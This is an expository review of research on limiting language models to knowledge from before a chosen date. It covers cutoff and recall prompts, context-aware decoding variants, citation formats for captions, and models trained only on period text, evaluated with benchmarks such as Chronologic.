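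For the factual and counterfactual sets, success meant the model switched from one of two answers to the other. For the semantic set, the definition only had to move closer to the older meaning, so a definition that still mentioned the app could count as a success.

The counterfactual set shows the limit of the method. To answer the Olympics question, the model has to disregard the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. Reasoning models did much better on this set: DeepSeek-R1 scored 70 to 72 percent and OpenAI's o3 scored 48 to 53 percent.

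A model can give the expected answer and still use what it knows. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine models forecast the answers to 477 yes-or-no questions. Some outcomes were known before every model's training cutoff, and the others only after all the cutoffs. The models had lower errors on the first group, whose answers they could have learned. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 closed only 48 percent of the gap between the groups. It closed 91 percent on business questions and 33 percent on political ones. The researchers suggest that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of elections and wars harder to suppress.

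The models' explanations rarely showed the remaining advantage. With the cutoff instruction and step-by-step reasoning, about 98 percent of explanations did not refer to later events, so a tool such as TimeSPEC would have nothing to remove from them. The remaining gap in squared error was 0.097 for reasoning models and 0.067 for the others, although the reasoning models' success on the counterfactual questions might suggest that their gap would be smaller. This may be because reasoning helps a model work out which answer the cutoff calls for but does not remove the knowledge that influences a probability.

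The 48 percent measures suppressed knowledge imperfectly, because models also have a legitimate advantage on events close to their cutoffs. But two results support Li and colleagues' view that much of the gap comes from leakage. Human forecasters found the two groups almost equally hard, with errors of 0.232 and 0.243. The errors of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also jumped at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 and 0.17, even though the cutoffs were four months apart.

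Asking the model what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 had to answer as of a past date, the share of facts it labeled as already known fell from 39 to 1 percent, while its accuracy hardly changed.

### Having the model recall the cutoff first

A more effective prompt makes the model write a short sentence before it answers. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*. In Self-Recall, the model restates its cutoff. In Question-Recall, it states relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. The table gives the share of correct answers to counterfactual questions.

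| Model | Cutoff instruction alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asai and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning leads the model to bring up relevant facts from after the cutoff, while the short recall sentences keep it to facts from before then. The combined prompt also raised Llama's score on the factual questions from 68 to 80 percent and GPT-4o's from 65 to 74, but gpt-oss-120b's fell from 81 to 79.

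These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. With the same cutoff instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 57 percent of the counterfactual questions in this experiment but 14 percent in the one by Gao and colleagues. The newer experiment kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The combined prompt raised average success from 72 to 89.5 percent and did best at all ten cutoffs. However, the right answer was always "no" under these cutoffs, so a prompt that made the model deny more events would also have scored well.

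Self-Recall is safer than Question-Recall for captions. Question-Recall prompts the model for outside facts, such as the 1986 bus deregulation, which it could then include in the description. With either prompt, a program should remove the recall sentence before anyone reads the caption.

### Why the stated year can change without the verb tense

A model told that the year is 2018 will often repeat that year when asked, but may not write from that point in time. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared the year a model states with the year its verbs imply. They had models continue fragments such as "In 2015 there". If "was" and "were" are more likely to come next than present and future forms, the model treats 2015 as past. The implied current year is the first year for which present and future forms are more likely.

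The researchers then stated a current year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and repeated the test for every year from 1900 to 2250. The table shows how often each measure matched the given year exactly.

| Model | Stated year matched | Year implied by verb tense matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, further trained with a year in its system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
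| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The year implied by OLMo2-1B's verb tenses stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave. After training on examples with every year shifted, the model matched the target verb tense for only one of eight target years. Editing the weights that link years to tenses brought the implied year within six years of all eight targets, but the model still stated the current year as 2022 or 2023. The implied and stated years therefore seem to depend on different parts of what the model has learned.

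The test used sentence fragments and counted near misses as failures, so the table doesn't show how often captions contain the wrong tense. But the results are a reason to check a caption's verbs as well as its dates. A caption with a 2018 reference date should not say that a scheme planned for 2019 "was" a success, or that boardings "were still rising" in 2018, as if the writer knew when the rise ended.

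### Context-aware decoding

Instead of asking the model to rely on the source, an operator can change the scores from which it chooses each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding for this purpose. The model calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. It does this twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without, and combines the results:

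new score = (1 + α) × logit with the source − α × logit without the source

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and zero gives ordinary decoding. Rearranging the formula shows what it rewards:

new score = logit with the source + α × (logit with the source − logit without the source)

A word gains more if the source makes it much more likely. Here is an example with α = 0.5:

| Word | Logit with the source | Logit without the source | New score |
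|---|---|---|---|
| Supported word | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| Outside word | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.30 |

Ordinary decoding ranks the outside word first, with a logit of 2.2 against 2.0 for the supported word. The source raised the supported word's logit by 1.5 and the outside word's by only 0.2, so in this example the adjustment reverses the order for any α above about 0.15.

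The supported word is certain to be chosen only if the model always picks the word with the highest score. Many systems instead pick words at random according to their probabilities. If these were the only two candidates, the outside word's chance would fall from 55 to 39 percent, so it would still appear often.

Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for news summaries and assessed them with FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency. For LLaMA-30B, the score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 47.7 to 66.4 on BBC articles. FLAN-T5 XXL, already trained to follow instructions, gained less, rising from 90.4 to 93.1 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, and FactKB doesn't count true additions separately.

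The formula can also fail on captions, because a source can make a word more likely without supporting it. Suppose the prompt without the source says only "Write a caption." Nothing in it suggests buses or 2018, so "pandemic" has a logit of 0.5. Adding the bus table raises the logit to 2.2, because the model associates the table's title and dates with what came next. The new score for "pandemic" is 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.05, which is higher than the supported word's 2.75, so the method favors the kind of addition it is meant to prevent.

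An operator could try to avoid this by keeping the title and dates in both prompts and removing only the monthly figures. "Pandemic" would then be about as likely in both, like the outside word in the table above. This proposal follows from the formula and needs testing on real captions.

### Later decoding methods

Context-aware decoding can also make correct answers wrong. Across the six models that Lee and colleagues used for the strict prompt, it gained 7.8 points on passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training but lost 2.1 on ordinary passages. On ordinary passages, it changed 7.1 percent of the previously correct answers to wrong ones. In one case, the passage read "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice" and the question was who played Zooey. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with ordinary decoding, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to "Zooey Rice". The model already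 gave the actor's name a high score without the passage, so the passage did little to raise it.

Their alternative makes two comparisons. One keeps the passage but reverses the instruction, telling the model to ignore the passage. The other keeps the instruction but substitutes an unrelated passage. If D marks the reversed instruction and E the unrelated passage, the score is:

new score = full score + 1.0 × (full score − score with D) + 0.5 × (full score − score with E)

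This decoding method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but made 3.7 percent of correct answers wrong. When used with the strict prompt, it added 6.5 and 7.3 points on the two tests with false passages. Generating an answer took 3.1 times as long as with ordinary decoding.

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, address the same harm differently. If the source barely changes the probabilities and the model is confident without it, their method uses the scores from the prompt without the source. This stops an unhelpful passage from changing answers the model already gets right, which is useful in question answering. In a caption, however, it could keep words that a strict checker would reject. For example, after "bus use fell in the", a model might be equally confident of "2020 pandemic" with or without the bus table, and the method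 would keep those words.

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to every word that appears in the source. On BBC articles, the simplest version gave Llama 3 8B a FactKB score of 66.3, compared with 45.8 for context-aware decoding. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the scores were 95.2 and 94.6. The bonus was less effective when a passage contradicted what the model had learned. Mistral 7B answered 36 percent of questions about such passages correctly with the bonus and 50 percent with context-aware decoding.

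For the bus table, this bonus would make "pandemic" less likely, since the word isn't in the table. It would also make "a tenth" less likely, even though it's a correct calculation, because it doesn't appear in any cell. The bonus wouldn't discourage an unsupported claim made entirely from the table's own words.

A further option targets knowledge from after a date. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2025) guide a large model with two small ones, one trained further on the information to forget and the other on the information to keep. For each word, the method adds a multiple of the difference between the small models' scores to the large model's score:

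new score = large model's score + α × (score from the "keep" model − score from the "forget" model)

Words that are likely only under the "forget" model become less likely to be chosen. The method significantly reduced Gemma 3 27B's recall of company mergers, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. By Merchant and Levy's formula, two 4-billion-parameter helper models add about 30 percent to the computation for each word. Preparing them takes further work, and the adjustment can become noise if their answer format differs from the large model's.

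All these methods need the model's word scores, which is why Tao and Agrawal could not run theirs on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2. Users of such models have to rely on prompts and output formats, but they may not lose much. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques, including prompting, further training and two decoding methods, across 11 models. Average gains were close to zero on the two more realistic of the three test sets, because techniques that helped with one kind of source did worse with another. Prompting was among the most stable and least resource-intensive approaches.

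The comparison covers question answering and fact-checking. Its goal differs from that of a strict description because a model scored a point for giving its memorised answer when a passage was irrelevant. For choosing a captioning technique, the results for relevant and conflicting passages are therefore more useful than the overall average.

### Citations and a separate field for context

Some output formats can make unsupported claims easier to find, and they work with any model that follows instructions. The two formats described here are proposals for captions and summaries, and anyone who adopts them should measure unsupported additions before and after the change.

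In the first format, the model must cite a cell or passage for every claim. *AdapTime* (2026), a method for answering questions about time, has a similar step. After a first answer, the model rereads the source and identifies the sentences that support its answer. If it finds none, the prompt encourages it to revise the answer.

Requiring a citation for each sentence is too loose, because a model could cite October 2018 for "October 2018 was the busiest month before the pandemic" when the table supports only "October 2018 was the busiest month". The prompt should therefore also ask for one claim per sentence. A program can then confirm that each cited cell exists and repeat any calculation, and a person or a judge can check whether the cell supports the wording.

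The second format gives outside context its own field, with a label, a date and a source. For the bus table, whose 48 rows run in order from January 2015, the output could look like this:

| Field | Statement | Support | Date the fact became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Boardings rose by a tenth between 2015 and 2018 | Totals of rows 1–12 and 37–48 | Within the source |
| Description | October 2018 was the busiest month | Row 46 | Within the source |
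| Context | Bus use fell in the 2020 pandemic | A named statistical release | 2020 |

A website could show the context below the caption, while an archive could leave it out.

A context field adds text, and any facts in it need checking against an outside reference. The model may also fill the field just because it is there, so the instruction should let the model leave it empty. Citations make prose stilted, although a program can hide them from readers and keep them for the checker.

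Operators need to take care with dates when they supply context to the model as well as asking the model for it. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) reports that, in one test, displaying collection dates with web pages lowered the accuracy of five models by 3.5 to 15.2 percentage points compared with omitting the date fields. The test changed the fields, their explanation and the dates together, so it is unclear which caused the loss. An operator should at least label each date as that of the event, its publication or the page's collection, and test the prompt with and without the date.

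### Outside knowledge needed to read the source

A model cannot follow a prompt that bans all outside knowledge, because it needs such knowledge to read the source. If the bus table's column heading were "Boardings (000s)", a cell containing 3,400 would mean 3.4 million boardings, but the table doesn't explain the abbreviation. A model that took the ban literally could report 3,400 boardings or refuse to interpret the column. Similar problems arise with "SA" for seasonally adjusted data, "FY18" for a financial year, and codes for places or missing values.

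Some of this knowledge has to match the period of the source. In a British report from 1950, "billion" usually means a million million, but a present-day reader will take it to mean a thousand million. A cutoff instruction may help, since Gao and colleagues found, using semantic questions, that models can often shift towards an older meaning when a prompt gives them a date. Putting the definition in the prompt, along with any notes that came with the data, is safer.

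The prompt can therefore allow outside knowledge for interpretation but not for new claims. For the bus table, it could read:

> Describe only what the table shows. You may use general knowledge to interpret units, abbreviations and labels, and you may calculate from the figures. Do not add events, causes, later developments or comparisons with other places. If a label is unclear, say so.

A test of this prompt should count misread labels and missing calculations as well as out-of-scope additions. Otherwise, a model that copies a few cells and explains nothing would get a perfect score.

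## Models that write from within a past period

Historians, novelists and students sometimes ask a model to write as if it lived in the period it describes. The model then has to avoid wording and assumptions from the wrong time, as well as factual errors. A writer in 1913 imagined sunrise on the moon as a display of rich colours, since nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. If a model writing as someone from 1913 describes a black sky and hard shadows, its description is accurate but anachronistic.

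### Prompting, fine-tuning and training on old books

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) used that passage in a study of how to make a model write like a book from 1905 to 1914. They prompted GPT-4o with the publication date and either one or 20 passages from the period. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on about 2,000 passages and their continuations. They also trained a small model, GPT-1914, from scratch on books published between 1880 and 1914.

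A separate model then estimated when each continuation was written. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution of these estimated dates and the distribution for real passages, where 0 means identical.

| Method | Difference from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one passage in the prompt | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, 20 passages in the prompt | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 |

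The date estimator dated most of GPT-4o's continuations to the 21st century, and extra examples didn't help. The fine-tuned model matched the period as well as GPT-1914 did, but the estimator probably relies on coarse features of style, so the researchers also asked people to judge the text.

The test used 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, then part of Germany, and another explained beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus instead of a poor diet. Three models answered a question based on each passage: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 200 of the other passages.

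Three experts first judged whether each answer was plausible for 1914. They accepted 48 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 64 percent of GPT-4o's and 80 percent of the fine-tuned model's. They found the task hard, often had to do research, and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55. One recurring problem was deciding how ethnocentric an answer had to be to pass for 1914.

A new group of experts then tried to pick out the real passage from among the three models' answers. They chose the real passage 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent, GPT-4o's 10 percent and GPT-4o-mini's 4 percent. The fine-tuned model's output had passed a date estimator, but it still differed from the real passage in ways that readers could detect. Up to 20 percent of the prompted models' outputs, depending on the model, contained a disclaimer that something was "not yet known" in 1914,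 which nobody in 1914 would have written.

Underwood and colleagues concluded that training on period text is the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism, although GPT-1914 wrote less coherently than the modern models. Neither human test included its answers, so the study doesn't show whether readers would have found them more authentic.

### How Chronologic sets its questions

A larger team led by the same researcher has since tested much newer models. For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. The texts include diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels, some published in Bombay, Madras and Tokyo. Nobody alive can reliably write in the language of the time, so the correct answers come, with rare exceptions, from the texts themselves.

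| Group | Questions | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 359 | Supplies a missing phrase or sentence |
| Generation | 273 | Writes a short passage, or a line of dialogue for a character |
| Knowledge | 234 | Gives a fact, draws a conclusion, or declines to answer |

Each question comes with a metadata frame, a short description of who is speaking and when. For example, one frame specifies a 1922 history of education in India by Baman Das Basu, a physician and nationalist. The question is how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education there. Basu's answer is that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One wrong answer comes from an 1882 British government commission, which credits Macaulay. Both answers are authentic period prose, so a model needs to match the speaker as well as the date.

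Some questions test whether the model can leave out what it knows. One is about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, and the model must answer it from the perspective of a 1924 radio handbook. The correct answer is "insufficient information", because these antennas did not exist until the 1940s.

Some of the books may have been in the commercial models' training data, so the team avoided famous authors and tested for memorization. They asked four models to each fill in 60 names from 16 of the books, and none of the 240 answers was correct.

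### How Chronologic scores the answers

One score, based on likelihood, compares the probability that the model assigns to the authentic answer with the probabilities it assigns to several wrong ones, some false and some too modern in style. The model gets a question right if it assigns the highest probability to the authentic answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, but the method works only if its word probabilities are available.

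The other score applies to a model's free-form answers. For 520 of the simpler questions, a judge model compares each answer with the authentic one, with neither labeled. The answer passes if the judge rates it at least as good.

The other 346 questions, which include all the generation ones, have no single right answer. For these, the judge compares the model's answer with each authentic answer and each wrong one, and picks the better fit for the context every time. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, converts the results into a strength θ for each answer:

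P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The final score depends on Δ, the strength of the model's answer minus the average strength of the authentic ones:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.2 + bΔ))

The team estimated b from comparisons among reference answers. They set the constant to 2.2 so that an answer as strong as the average authentic one scores 0.90. They chose this benchmark of 90 out of 100 for authentic answers to make the scale easier to read.

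One question asks how a US Army engineer in 1861 would have judged whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". The two authentic answers had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65, about 4.5 below their average of about 2.87 (Δ ≈ −4.5), and its score was only 0.16. The judge recorded no reasons, but for this question it was instructed to reject answers that are too confident about the future of rifled guns. GPT-4o's answer mentions no later event, so dating each claim would reveal nothing to remove.

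Six people also compared 90 pairs of answers. They agreed with one another in 67 percent of cases and with the automatic ranking in 69 percent. Two models' generation scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

Two classifiers score wording separately, because neither people nor general-purpose judges are good at dating style. An 1888 medical textbook states, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A present-day model wrote instead that the "primary driver" of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation. All of these words existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960. Unlike "real cause," it also allows for other causes.

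The date classifier learned from 66,000 passages published between 1700 and the 2020s. It sometimes misdates authentic passages, so the team compares its error on each answer with its errors on authentic passages of similar date and length. A model scores 100 if the errors on its answers are distributed like the errors on authentic passages, and less if they cluster towards one end of that range. The other classifier estimates whether a person or a language model wrote the answer.

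### Talkie leads on likelihood, GPT models in free writing

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text, so comparing the two shows the effect of the training text. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model gave the authentic answer the highest probability.

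| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, before chat training | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on old books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Models trained on modern text can do worse than chance on the longer answers because they assign a higher probability to modern phrasing than to the authentic wording. Talkie scored highest in this test, which included only open models. The GPT models were included only in the free-writing test, where the ranking was very different.

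| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date score | Average date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, after chat training | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 years |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 years |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 years |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 years |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | −1.9 years |
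| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 years |

A positive date error means the writing looks too modern. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average, so individual answers can be off by much more than the average.

GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are effectively tied on generation, about 18 points below authentic answers. Talkie's small lead over GPT-4o on generation isn't significant either. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples nearly eliminated its date error and improved its generation score, but lowered its score on cloze questions by 27 points.

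### Caricature and the wrong context

The newest models tend to exaggerate the past. Underwood and colleagues found that models often add "thee" and "thou" where they don't belong in dialogue for 19th-century novels, and can make female characters unnaturally pious. Models overplay the features that most clearly separate old prose from current norms. A date classifier may score such text well because the exaggerated features do come from the past.

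GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra also scored low on the authenticity classifier, at 29 and 24 out of 100, while the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 88. The team advises against giving this measure much weight, because fine-tuning improves it easily.

The team tested whether models use the metadata frame by shuffling the frames, so that GPT-5.4 received the right question with the wrong speaker and period. Its generation score fell from 68 to 54, its knowledge score from 93 to 86 and its cloze score from 90 to 84. A prompt that specifies only "a Victorian" loses some of the benefit of the correct frame. Since GPT-5.4 still scored 54 on generation with the wrong frame, a moderate generation score doesn't prove that a model has adopted the right perspective.

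### Filtering the training text

Training a model only on text from before a chosen date is meant to remove all later knowledge. This is simplest with recent web pages. *DatedGPT* is a family of twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each trained on about 100 billion tokens. The researchers selected pages by the date a web crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it can't contain news from 2016.

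Old print is hard to date because catalogue records can be wrong and a genuine old book may carry a modern introduction, footnote or library stamp. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on English text from 1700 to 1913. They removed ownership stamps, web addresses, publishers' details and editors' credits from the text, among other things.

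*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes the most detailed audit, which covers 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. The audit searches for words such as "gestapo", for ISBNs, and for years after 1918 in date phrases. Years alone are unreliable evidence, because an encyclopedia's "1989" was a misreading of 1289, and a 1908 newspaper could correctly mention a loan running until 1968. The audit therefore combines dates with spelling, since later print used "-cja" where much of the older print had "-cya".

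Modern translations of old works still passed the filter because one of the two sources, a library of literary works, classifies each title by the period of the original. Kocur estimates that later text from this library makes up 0.04 to 0.38 percent of the corpus.

Teaching the model to answer questions can reintroduce modern language and ideas, because modern people or models usually write the sample answers. Luo and colleagues accept a sample answer only if all its words, apart from a short list of function words, come from one source passage. The DatedGPT team uses nearly the same rule. Talkie's developers began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used one Claude model as a judge and another as a conversation partner. They acknowledge that this shaped Talkie's behaviour anachronistically, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after the process.

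### Checking where a model's knowledge ends

The DatedGPT team checked the boundary by measuring perplexity, or how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability per token)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The team gave the models headlines about listed companies from each quarter between 2013 and 2024. The 2020 model's relative perplexity began to rise around its cutoff and then rose steadily. The other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. This is good evidence that most of the training text predates each model's cutoff, but a few leaked documents could easily go undetected in an average over many headlines.

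In a more direct test, Luo and colleagues asked several models to recall facts about 1,744 events from 1700 onwards. To meet the strict standard, an answer had to give the correct year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The lenient standard required only the detail.

| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, strict | Later events, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
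| TypewriterLM, larger set of sample answers | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930, after chat training | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

"Earlier" and "later" mean before and after each model's own cutoff. The leak rates are very low, but TypewriterLM failed to recall most events from before its cutoff, so it would probably also fail to recall many later events that had leaked into its training data.

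The same problem affects a test by He, Lv and colleagues (2025) in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. They built 26 models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024 and had each complete a list of US presidents. All 73 guesses about elections after a model's cutoff were wrong. But the models also got 16 of the 83 guesses about earlier elections wrong, so their errors on later elections are weaker evidence that they lack knowledge from after their cutoffs.

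Later facts can leak into these models. Talkie's training text was supposed to end on 31 December 1930, but Levine and colleagues' filter missed some later text. When asked who was US president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues attribute this exchange to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion version in another. They also report that the larger model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

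Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their models to a flaw in library records. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely sources were a mineral resources yearbook that began in 1882 and a congressional journal that began in 1789. Library catalogues can date every volume of a serial by the year of the first, so volumes published decades later pass a date filter.

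A clean cutoff still doesn't place a model in a particular year. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One reply named James Buchanan as the current president and Abraham Lincoln as his expected successor. Breen suggests that the etiquette manuals used in chat training, one of them from 1859, make Talkie sound Victorian in conversation. But when a Chronologic question specified the year, Talkie sounded nearly 13 years too modern on average. Both errors are anachronisms, even though all the material may predate 1931.

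### What a dated model loses

Old text is scarce and badly transcribed. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer transcription models make fewer errors but can insert modern facts, which is a more serious problem for training a model to write from within a past period than the modernised spelling that affects archives.

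Talkie did worse than its modern twin on standard tests, but removing questions anachronistic for 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. TypewriterLM answered 43 percent of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77 percent for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model.

Part of the gap in test scores between period models and modern ones comes from the language of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of everyday reasoning questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent and the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54 percent, which narrowed the gap from 30 points to 14.

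Models with recent cutoffs lose less capability, because the web has plenty of text from each recent year. The DatedGPT models averaged 39 to 42 percent across seven tests, about the same as other small models, but they are far too small to match a leading model. The 2018 version could not mention the 2020 pandemic in a caption for the bus table, but it would probably make more ordinary mistakes with the figures than a leading model would.

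Removing later knowledge from a model can replace anachronisms with fabrications, because the model doesn't always say when it lacks an answer. When the DatedGPT team asked their 2024 model about Claude Code, which was released in 2025, it invented an answer. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in a model trained only on Classical Chinese. The model's perplexity was 2.4 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, so it did distinguish between them. But it used phrases such as "I do not know" in only 3.5 percent of its responses to unfamiliar questions, compared with 8.3 percent for familiar ones. It had learned this pattern from its training texts, in which officials often claim ignorance out of politeness before giving a confident answer.

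### Whether a model has to be ignorant of the future

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, argue that a model trained on modern text retains what it was trained on, and that prompting cannot fully remove this hindsight. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot set aside the knowledge that the Second World War followed. They trained their own models, the Ranke-4B family, only on text from before a fixed cutoff date.

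Underwood's team leaned towards this view in 2025, but its later paper *Chronologic* shifts the emphasis. It suggests that the first convincing historical chatbots may be models with knowledge of later periods that reflect on how the past differed. It cites the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that people understand the past by bringing it together with their own world, rather than by recovering it uncontaminated by the present.

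The main evidence is that models can recognise their own failures. For each answer that scored below 0.5, the team asked the model that wrote it to choose between that answer and the authentic one. Reasoning models chose the authentic answer 71 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In an informal test, Claude Opus 5 identified an AI-written sentence about sleeves in an 1870s ladies' magazine because a real fashion writer would have named a fabric or type of sleeve, and the sentence named neither.

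These results show that a model can recognise the better answer when it is given the authentic text. Someone asking for an imitation usually has no authentic text to supply, and the team didn't test whether models can repair their answers without it.

The free-writing scores don't settle the argument either, because GPT-6 Astra and Talkie differ in far more than their knowledge of the later world. The fairest comparison is between Talkie and its modern twin, where training on period text clearly improved the likelihood scores. But the twin wasn't tested on free writing, and nobody has yet trained a period-only model with the abilities of a leading commercial one.

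The better choice depends on the use. For a museum label or a line of dialogue, a leading model with a specific frame currently gives the best result, and an editor can remove the caricature. For estimating what people in 1913 expected, the model's unstated knowledge of later events matters more, and telling it to ignore those events suppresses only part of that knowledge. A dated model is safer here, though possibly weaker, as long as someone has tested it for leaks.

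An editor could also use the two kinds of model together, by having a leading model write the text and then looking for phrases to which a dated model gives a much lower probability than a modern one does. "Primary driver" might stand out this way in an answer set in 1888. Kocur placed period and later vocabulary in matched sentences and found that the largest Polish model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words, while two modern models showed no such gap. This method would need testing on real output, because names and technical terms that are rare in the old corpus could cause false alarms.
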